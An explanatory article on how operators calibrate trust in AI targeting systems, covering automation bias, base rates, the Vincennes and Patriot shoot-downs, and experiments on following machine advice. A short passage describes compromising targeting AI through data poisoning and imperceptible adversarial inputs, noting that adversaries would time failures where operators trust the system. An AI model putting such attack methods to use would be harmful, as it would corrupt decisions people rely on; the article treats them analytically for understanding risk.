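# Trust in AI targeting systems: how operators decide when to rely on them, and what happens after a compromise

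## What it means to trust a targeting system

AI targeting systems are software that armed forces use to find, identify and rank the things they may attack. Militaries in the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought AI into this work, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI. The systems generally work as decision-support systems, which give information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision.

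The operator can rarely redo the machine's work. An officer looking at a marked vehicle on a screen may have a photograph, a label and a confidence score, but not the thousands of images behind the label, and often has little time. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later research builds on, that trust guides what people do with a machine when it is too complex for them to understand fully.

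### From sensor to strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides targeting into two kinds. Deliberate targeting covers targets planners know about in advance, and for air strikes the planning cycle takes about 72 hours. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for that cycle. It has six steps: find, fix (confirm what the object is and exactly where), track, target (choose a response and get approval), engage and assess. The steps can overlap, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete them all with very little outside coordination.

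AI enters at several points. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, described how the US Army's Maven Smart System marks images for analysts to review and then carries a strike request up the chain of command. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, added further functions, such as suggesting which threats to engage first and which unit should fire. Combined with the doctrine, the sequence looks roughly like this:

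| Step | The work | What AI contributes | Who can reject the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up a possible target | Computer vision marks images for review | The intelligence analyst, who can discard the object |
| Identify | Analysts confirm what the object is and where | A classifier proposes a label, often with a confidence score | The analyst |
| Rank | Staff order targets by their value to the commander's aims | Software suggests priorities and suitable firing units | Targeting staff, then the commander who approves the list |
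| Check | Staff compare the target with the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list | Software brings lists and intelligence together in one place | The validation board or operations staff, with legal advice |
| Approve | A commander decides whether to strike | Software carries the request up and the order down | The commander |
| Assess | Analysts judge the damage | Software stores and collates the reports | The analyst, and the commander who decides on a second strike |

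AI recommendations are thus concentrated in the first three steps, but AI use is spreading beyond them. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, the Pentagon has reportedly even used AI in its war with Iran to evaluate whether targeting is legal.

People can refuse at every step, but their refusals do not carry equal weight. When the risk of misjudging a target is high, a commander can choose to ask the intelligence agencies to vet it before it goes to the validation board. The doctrine describes vetting as a way to clarify risk and uncertainty, not to share responsibility for them. The agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to strike, so the strike can go ahead even if an agency has put its doubts on record.

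Approval also comes late, after an analyst has accepted the classifier's label and a planner has matched a weapon to the object, so the commander is judging other people's judgments of the machine as much as the machine itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count this as a risk. Officers learn, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they receive, but they may stop if they believe the software has already cross-checked everything. Some in the US Air Force would limit AI to narrow jobs for a related reason. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force official Luke Cropsey argued that operators in such jobs still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess them.

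### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform well when its errors would matter. Reliance is the person's behavior, whether they follow the system's output or set it aside. Reliability is how often the system's output is correct under stated conditions.

Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because trust is only one influence on behaviour. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a tired analyst with forty alerts waiting may accept labels she does not much trust.

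Trust is hard to observe. Researchers measure it using questionnaires, brain recordings, facial expressions or a user's willingness to act on advice (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, *Trusted Partners*, 2021), but these methods do not all capture the same thing. Counting accepted recommendations, for example, measures reliance rather than trust. This distinction matters after a compromise (deliberate interference by an adversary), since soldiers may keep using a system they no longer trust because they have nothing else.

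Trust can also rest on different grounds, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the system does and how well it has done it so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For a targeting aid, performance is the record of correct and false alerts. Process might mean knowing that the software recognizes a vehicle by its outline and needs a clear view of it. Purpose means being assured that the makers built the aid to serve the force now using it, for roughly the job it is now doing. An ordinary mistake counts against performance, while sabotage also undermines purpose because the system now serves an adversary. A good record from before the sabotage is then weak evidence about whether the next alert is correct.

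Engineers therefore cannot create trust through system design alone. Konaev and colleagues found that US defence research concentrated on features meant to "build trust into the system", such as transparency and robustness. They consider those features necessary but want more research on the people who use the systems, whose attitudes vary with age, country and experience.

### Calibrated trust, and two ways to miss it

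The aim is calibrated trust, trust that matches the system's actual reliability in the case at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. The area above the line is overtrust, which leads people to misuse a system by relying on it where they should not, and the area below is distrust, which leads to disuse. Their examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

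Trust that is right on average can still be inadequate, and Lee and See also consider its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a system can get much worse while its user's trust hardly changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. A person whose trust has high functional specificity may trust an aid to detect vehicles but doubt its ability to tell a fuel truck from a missile launcher. Trust with high temporal specificity follows changes in the system's capability from one moment to the next, for example when fog comes in.

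The user of a decision aid has to judge case by case whether to trust it, whereas the passenger of a self-driving car decides whether to trust the system as a whole, according to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). Yet much research still asks people for one overall rating of trust, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out. Such a rating cannot show whether people's trust matches the system's capability under the conditions they encounter.

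Automation bias is one form of miscalibrated trust. It means following a machine's wrong output, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst confirms a "missile launcher" because the software labelled it as one, even though the video shows a water tanker. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than the alternative. For example, an officer ignores the software's correct warning that a building on the target list is now a clinic, because the software was wrong last week.

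Experiments suggest that people can trust automated advice too much. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, reports a study in which pilots with computer advice on de-icing outperformed pilots without it when the advice was correct, but did worse when it was wrong. In another study, operators who redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight seemed to accept recommendations more readily as the level of automation rose. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* notes that people may defer in this way even when contrary evidence is available to them. A trusting personality may not be the cause. In an experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust,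 though they say the idea needs further study.

Algorithm aversion is harder to establish, because an observer has to know that the rejected advice was better than what replaced it. Several years ago DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants into fighter cockpits, and at least one pilot switched the tool off before it could support the flight, as TWZ reported in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The pilot chose not to rely on the assistant, but that was algorithm aversion only if the assistant would have helped.

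The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes conflicting results on whether calibrated trust improves performance, and concludes that calibration alone does not guarantee better performance. One reason is that people and machines may fail on the same cases. If an analyst and a classifier both struggle with the same blurred images, knowing when to doubt the classifier helps the analyst little, because she can't identify what is in those images any better herself.

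In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to how widely the concept of calibrated trust is applied, not to the concept itself. Calibration assumes that someone can tell which outputs were correct, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that the options and goals are already settled. Benk and Sokol accept these assumptions for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the possible states and outcomes are known, but reject them for large-world problems, where they are not. Targeting involves both kinds of problem. The question of whether a vehicle is a missile launcher has a right answer, even if nobody learns it until after the strike. But no test set can measure how often a machine is right about whether destroying the launcher justifies the likely deaths in the house next door. Calibrated trust is therefore a sensible standard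 for finding and identifying targets, but a much weaker one for deciding whether to approve a strike.

### What one alert is worth

Even for identification, a headline accuracy figure does not tell an operator how far to trust a particular alert. Suppose an aid flags 90% of real targets and 5% of other objects. An operator could easily take this to mean that nine alerts in ten are right. Whether they are depends on the base rate, the share of objects in view that are targets in the first place. Here is the same aid applied to 2,000 objects in two settings:

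| | 1 object in 20 is a target | 1 object in 2 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 900 |
| False alerts | 95 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 49% | about 95% |
| Targets missed | 10 | 100 |
| Share of all objects sorted correctly | 94.75% | 92.5% |

If a system flags 90% of targets and 5% of harmless objects, the share of its alerts that are right is 0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, or the share of all objects that are targets. On a road where about 5% of vehicles are military targets and the rest are civilian, only about half of the alerts are right, because the many civilian vehicles produce slightly more false alerts than the few military ones produce correct alerts. If only 1 object in 100 were a target, about 15% of alerts would be right.

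Overall accuracy, shown in the last row, can be misleading. It is slightly higher on the civilian road, even though the alerts there are far worse. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on that road, which is more accurate than the aid.

The absence of a flag also means something different in the two settings. On the civilian road, about 1 unflagged object in 180 is a target. In the second setting, nearly 1 in 10 is, so an operator there who treats unflagged vehicles as harmless is taking a real risk. A unit that moves from one setting to the other with the same software needs to change how it treats both flagged and unflagged objects, and nothing in the software will remind it to do so.

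If a second sensor with the same two rates also flags the object on the civilian road, the probability that it is a target rises from 49% to about 94%, assuming the two sensors err independently. An analyst who looks again at the same image with the software's label already attached is not an independent check, so the gain may be much smaller.

Operators cannot rely on the confidence score alone to decide whether to trust a system's output. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say these scores are often dubious, because classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong labels.

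### When the tested figures stop holding

The calculation is valid only if the 90% and 5% figures still apply. Both would come from tests, and test results hold only while the system's inputs and training data remain similar to what they were when it was tested.

Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in images taken from the side and above. The testers then switched it to a different sensor, and it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. Simpson attributed the failure to the wrong training data. One experimental program is a poor guide to the accuracy of systems in service,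 but the gap is worrying because an operator who relied on the program's estimate would have seen no reason to stop using it.

Smaller changes in conditions can also make a classifier less reliable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the standard example of one that learned to recognise tanks from winter or European images and then has to find them in a desert. A classifier trained on sharp images may also struggle when only blurred ones are available in combat. More training data would help, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it.

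Reliability therefore depends partly on data integrity, which means that the data are accurate, current and free of unauthorized changes. The Air Force's training images may have met all three conditions, but they were the wrong images for the second sensor. Failures of this kind are honest errors, in which the output is wrong but no adversary caused it.

Stale data are a different problem. They were once correct but no longer are, and they can lead to a strike on the wrong place even when the software works perfectly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe US air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different commands. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send aircraft to it.

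In a compromise, an adversary interferes with the system's data, model, inputs or software. The adversary may corrupt the data the model learns from, which is called data poisoning, or leave the model unaltered and give it deceptive inputs when it is in use. Konaev and colleagues mention a well-known demonstration in which changes invisible to the human eye led an algorithm to classify a picture of a turtle as a gun.

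Stale data, ordinary model errors and deliberate tampering can each appear on the screen as a wrong label or a wrong location, so an operator may be unable to tell them apart. They differ in how well past experience helps predict them. If data may be stale, the operator can check its date and distrust whatever may have changed since. Ordinary errors cluster where conditions differ from those in training, and testers can measure how often they occur. An adversary chooses the time and place of a failure, and has every reason to choose cases where operators will approve a false alert because the system has been reliable.

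Ideally, a person's loss of trust would fit the cause. An outdated list would reduce trust in the list but not in the camera, while proof that an enemy had altered the model could justify abandoning the whole system at once. People seem to react less neatly. Mayer writes that users often begin by expecting near-perfect performance from machines and, after errors, trust them less than they deserve. The National Academies committee cites studies in which highly reliable automation failed and users then split into two groups with different levels of trust, a split that their general disposition to trust did not explain well. A 2021 US Air Force warning went further, predicting that confidence would vanish at once after a compromise.

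## Two air-defence errors: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

No enemy had tampered with the Aegis system aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988 or the US Army's Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003, but both cases bear on the Air Force's prediction. They show what crews do with a machine's output when they have minutes or seconds to decide. After the first Patriot error, commanders also had to choose whether to keep using a weapon that had just shot down an allied aircraft. The official records only partly support some writers' view that the *Vincennes* crew trusted its system too little and the Patriot crew trusted its system too much.

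### What Aegis showed and what the crew reported

Aegis tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors to them. On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus service to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

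The main record of the Vincennes case is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which tracked the aircraft second by second.

| | In the ship's computers | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
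| Altitude | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Falling shortly before launch; several operators remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots at the end | One operator remembered 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only code 6760 in Mode III, a mode open to civilian and military aircraft | Also a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Aircraft type | No information | An F-14 |
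| Intent | No information | Hostile: closing on the ship, ignoring warnings, away from the centre of the air route |

The data was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and sometimes flew along airline routes. The radar could not show the aircraft's size. An operator first labelled it "unknown – assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

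The display layout made things worse. Altitude appeared in a small text readout on the operators' consoles, but the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show it in real time. Operators could attach a label to any track on those screens. About three minutes after take-off, one of them mistakenly tagged this track "F-14", and the captain's main display showed that label from then on.

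The F-14 tag came from a stray signal. The identification supervisor had used a separate unit to query Flight 655's transponder as the aircraft left Bandar Abbas, but the unit's query window stayed near the airport instead of following the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the unit could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computers never linked the F-14 code to Flight 655.

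The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began to announce a descent, although his own readout would have shown a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which he unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the shrinking range and been misheard. The senior air-warfare officer passed the report to Rogers without looking at the readout in front of him, and testified about his operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers, busy with the gunboats, had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes.

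Other people read the situation better. The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing, and their captain judged it no threat. On the *Vincennes*, an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, since a climbing aircraft at that range could still attack. The timeline partly supports both views. Before anyone told him of a descent, Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles. But he held his fire at that range and gave the order only after the reports of a descent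 began.

The altitude, speed and transponder code come from recordings, and the *Sides* crew's accounts agree with them on the climb and the civilian code. Only testimony shows what Rogers and his senior officers called up on their own consoles, because investigators could not extract that data. Such testimony is less reliable than the recordings. The Department of Defense inquiry found that the altitude of 7,800 feet one operator remembered was the height of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit. Crowe at first repeated the crew's version to the public, saying that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

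The inquiry's verdict that Aegis worked as designed should also be treated with a little caution. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the system's reputation before the findings blamed the crew. The tapes support the verdict on the radar data. But Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the transponder query follow its target, so the design shared some of the blame.

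### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot fires interceptors from the ground at aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. Only a summary of its report is public.

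The Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Operators see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, so a misclassified friendly jet looks like a threat.

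In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalled that the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Patriot's apparent success also made the Army complacent.

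The sources disagree about which mode Patriot was in during some of the incidents. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", but a later study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of them and a person confirmed the wrong target. A person's approval may not have added much. The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system.

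They also had little to check the label against. The Defense Science Board found that the coded radio exchange that should identify friendly aircraft "performed very poorly". The same fault had appeared in training exercises before the war. Data links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

Base rates also contributed, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two shoot-downs made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, though they amount to only about one for every 20,000 sorties. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the one target engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These numbers are far too small to estimate reliability, but they suggest why a crew might need to trust Patriot's anti-radiation missile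 label less than its ballistic missile label.

The crews were not trained to make this distinction. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but Hawley found that operator training and tactics did not reflect this. He quoted the Army's classified inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. A culture of "trusting the system without question" had developed after 1991. For 12 years Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

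### What commanders did after the Tornado

Commanders kept using Patriot after it shot down the Tornado. According to Hawley, they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to check again before firing.

The F/A-18 was shot down while this safeguard was in place. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

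This account differs from Hawley's own 2007 report and the Defense Science Board's summary, which both say that Patriot classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. If the later account is right, the track that people on the ground were looking at did not correspond to any aircraft, so they had not mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot "out of the fight". The order cut reliance on the system for its main job, routine only weeks earlier, to almost nothing. No more missiles came, so it is unknown whether the order would have stayed in force after another attack.

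The public evidence for these decisions is thin. The accounts of the standby order, the misunderstood command and the Air Force's restriction all come from Hawley's 2017 paper, which he called "a mostly personal story". He was not at the batteries, but he had read inquiry documents and interviewed people in 2004 for an Army study of the shoot-downs, so his account is better than hearsay. He only inferred that the launch crew was not certain it had hit an F/A-18.

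How pilots came to regard the batteries is harder to establish. The Defense Science Board's summary does not address the question. It says that the aircraft in the third incident fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", and Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first. The pilot may have trusted friendly Patriots completely and not known that this was one. The Air Force's restriction is better evidence of lost confidence, but it records a decision by commanders, not what aircrews thought.

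The old rules had not returned by 2017, when Hawley wrote that the Air Force still kept authority over any Patriot shot. The Army added oversight to the chain of command that approves a shot and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, using scenarios like those of 2003, but it did not lengthen training much. It also developed new software to address the faults. Hawley reported in 2007 that crews in the software's operational test still made errors similar to those in Iraq, many for the same human reasons. Patriot stayed in service under tighter supervision, and its test record gave the Air Force little reason to loosen that supervision.

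### Too little trust and too much?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. The two systems are much alike, and each can leave identification to people, do it automatically, or fire on its own unless someone intervenes. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track and warned them that equipment can fail. They could identify tracks by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. The study concludes that the Army tended to rely on the machine and the Navy on its people.

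This is convincing for the Army, and Hawley's findings support it, but the argument is weaker for the Navy. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote was published in 1991, three years after the shoot-down, so it is poor evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The manual also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct identification signal did not come back, and doubting the equipment in this way makes a crew more likely to fire.

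The same study says that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats this and uses the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do. The 1988 inquiry does not support this account. Aegis held an altitude and a transponder code from which a person might have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner, but it did not make that identification itself, so the crew had none to reject. The operators misread those figures or did not look at them.

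The record contains little evidence of distrust of machines. The crew too quickly believed one electronic reading, the stray F-14 code, which is closer to automation bias. The regional commander agreed to the engagement partly because he had confidence in Aegis. The senior air-warfare officer trusted his operators so much that he did not check their reports against the machine.

It is fair to say that Patriot's culture before the war placed too much trust in the system, but this explains the Tornado shoot-down better than the F/A-18 one. A more sceptical crew facing the Tornado would still have had only a few seconds, a failing identification system and what might have been a missile heading for their radar. They could have held fire, but they could hardly have checked whether the system was right. By the time the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders had become warier and had added a safeguard.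 The battalion officer misunderstood what his order would make the system do, and he could have made that mistake even if he had doubted every label on his screen.

*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both accidents to flaws in the way the armed forces buy and develop software. Much of what the inquiries found fits this explanation. The Vincennes's large screens did not show altitude, its identification query window stayed on the airport after the airliner had left, and misclassifications had turned up in Patriot's tests years before the war. Trust is still relevant, because the organisation that told Patriot's crews to rely on the system already had evidence of its errors, and the crews had no good way to discover them for themselves.

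## Experiments on following or rejecting a machine's target identification

Investigators of the *Vincennes* and Patriot shoot-downs had to reconstruct what the crews had believed. In an experiment, researchers decide when a machine's advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it. Experiments are less realistic, because participants look at pictures on a screen and their mistakes don't kill anyone.

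### Camouflaged soldiers and "unknown" contacts

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

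The explanation changed how the students felt about the aid without improving it. If soldiers react the same way, a plausible explanation of a failure could lead them to rely on a system again before anyone has fixed it.

Soldiers also use devices that send a signal to a target and wait for its transponder to answer. A target without a working transponder shows up as "unknown" and may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested how people use an imperfect aid of this kind. Their 24 participants did a simulated identification task with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far the aid shifted a person's general leaning towards one answer or the other.

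Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted to it better than those who did not. Reliance on the aid correlated with trust in it but not with belief about its reliability, which fits Lee and See's view that beliefs affect behaviour only through attitudes. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a weak link between belief and reliance.

Wang and colleagues recommended telling users how reliable their system is. Doing so helps only while the figure is accurate. The accuracy estimate for the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program was inflated, so an operator who carefully adjusted their trust to match it would have been badly misled.

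Describing a system favorably can have a similar effect. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) reported an experiment in which people were likely to confirm false targets when an "expert" system had identified them.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The early experiments used small samples. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military identification task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

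Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they were told whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten real rounds, in which some of the features were partly or fully hidden.

After a respondent's first answer, a supposed team member usually gave an opinion, and the respondent could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, the respondent received no advice and the first answer stood.

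The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and no AI analysed the pictures. The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be.

The main outcome was how often people changed their answer after receiving AI advice. The researchers combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index of "AI background". People with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They suggest that complete novices are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too readily, and people who know it well can tell when to question it.

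The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than this account suggests, because a respondent who corrected a mistake after good advice counts towards the 25% just as much as one who abandoned a correct answer.

A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring harm. Horowitz and Kahn took the respondents who had done badly during practice and calculated what share of their switches to the algorithm's answer were improvements. The share was about 50% for people with little AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. The first group therefore gained nothing overall by following the AI, since they gave up a right answer about as often as a wrong one.

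Skill also affected how people took advice. Respondents who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The perfect scorers paid more attention to how the AI was described, changing their answer about 20% of the time when it was well tested and 16% when it was still in testing. The low scorers reacted about equally to both. The study treats practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, but they also measure ability, and skilled people have good reason to change their answers less often.

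Respondents whose general trust in AI was below the median took little notice of how well tested the algorithm was, while more trusting respondents followed a well-tested algorithm substantially more often than a less tested one. If operators are similar, announcing that a repaired system has passed its tests would have the least effect on those who distrust AI.

### West Point cadets and the public

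In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues, compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022. To make the groups similar, the researchers included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

At least for cadets, the results favour the prediction that military education would make officers more careful, since they expect to use AI systems in combat. The paper also considers the opposite prediction, that officers would be especially prone to automation bias because they work under time pressure and often lack technical training.

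| | Cadets, 2025 | Public, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The analysis covers only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a hidden feature could make it impossible to check the advice against the picture.

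The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often wrong advice misled people. The totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, since 236 cadets playing five rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of rounds, gives roughly 519 trials. A statistical model in the same paper uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the cadets were still misled less than half as often.

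The figures of about 45% for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, both groups kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those trials. Many of these people had probably already answered correctly and agreed with the AI, yet the study seems to count them as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in it. The figures therefore don't establish that either group was averse to algorithms, or support the paper's conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

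Cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, and guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. A person who is close to guessing loses little by taking someone else's advice, so some of what the study calls automation bias may have been a reasonable response to being bad at identifying aircraft. The cadets' advantage remains after the study's statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five untimed rounds are a rough measure of how well someone identifies aircraft in 10 seconds.

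The count may understate the gap between the groups. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and cadets probably gave more right first answers, so they would have had more chances to be misled.

Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into everyday use during that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is valid because the task requires no knowledge of technology and the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. They accept that the cadets' AI scores are higher partly because they were surveyed later. The groups also differ in nationality, since the cadets attend an American academy and the public sample comes from all nine countries.

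### What might explain the cadets' advantage

Kahn and colleagues think military education and teaching about AI are likely reasons for the difference, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet some AI, and its academic theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". Yet in their statistical model, AI background, practice scores and attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Only being a cadet did, and that could reflect the teaching, the kind of person West Point admits, the year of the survey or greater effort. The cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey.

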